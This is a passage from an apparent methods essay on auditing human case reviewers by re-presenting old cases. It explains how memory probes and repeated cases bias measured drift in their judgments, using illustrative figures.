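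The probe also spoils the next audit. She can easily forget a general notice that repeats may occur, but after the probe she knows that a batch of repeats has just gone through her queue, how old they were and what sort of case the auditor picks. In the next audit she may look out for old cases and try to match what she thinks she said. The probe also shows her the cases again, and a memory test can itself act as a reminder, as in the German panel survey.

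A company can limit the damage by probing only a random sample of its overseers and applying their R to the rest. If it probes 5 of 20, the margin of error on R falls from about 0.20 to 0.09, and the other 15 can take part in the next audit without having seen the probe. This assumes the 15 remember cases about as well as the 5 do. The company could also probe people who are about to leave the job, since they won't be in the next audit, although their memories may differ from those of newer colleagues.

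### Why each repeat should appear once

It's tempting to keep a fixed set of 60 cases and bring it back every three months, so that every audit uses the same yardstick. But at the third reading, the overseer has two earlier encounters to remember, and the latest is only three months old. If each encounter gives her an independent 20% chance of copying the old verdict, m rises to

1 − (0.80 × 0.80) = 0.36,

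and a real shift of 10 points looks like 6.4. By the fourth reading it looks like 5.1. An overseer whose standards keep drifting at the same speed would seem to be settling down. The figures are invented, but the direction is hard to avoid, because a case becomes more familiar each time it returns.

Having an overseer judge the same case a third time raises other problems. If someone reviewed her changed verdicts after the first audit, as they should when a repeat comes from real work, she may have heard the result. She may also have copied her second verdict from her first, so a third that matches both is weak evidence of a steady standard.

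Auditors can easily find old cases that they haven't already used as repeats. An overseer who judges 40 cases a day produces about 2,400 in 12 weeks, so an audit of 60 uses 2.5% of them, and four audits a year use 240. The auditor should list every case an overseer has seen in any role, including colleagues' old cases shown to her in earlier audits, so that none is accidentally given to her later as new.
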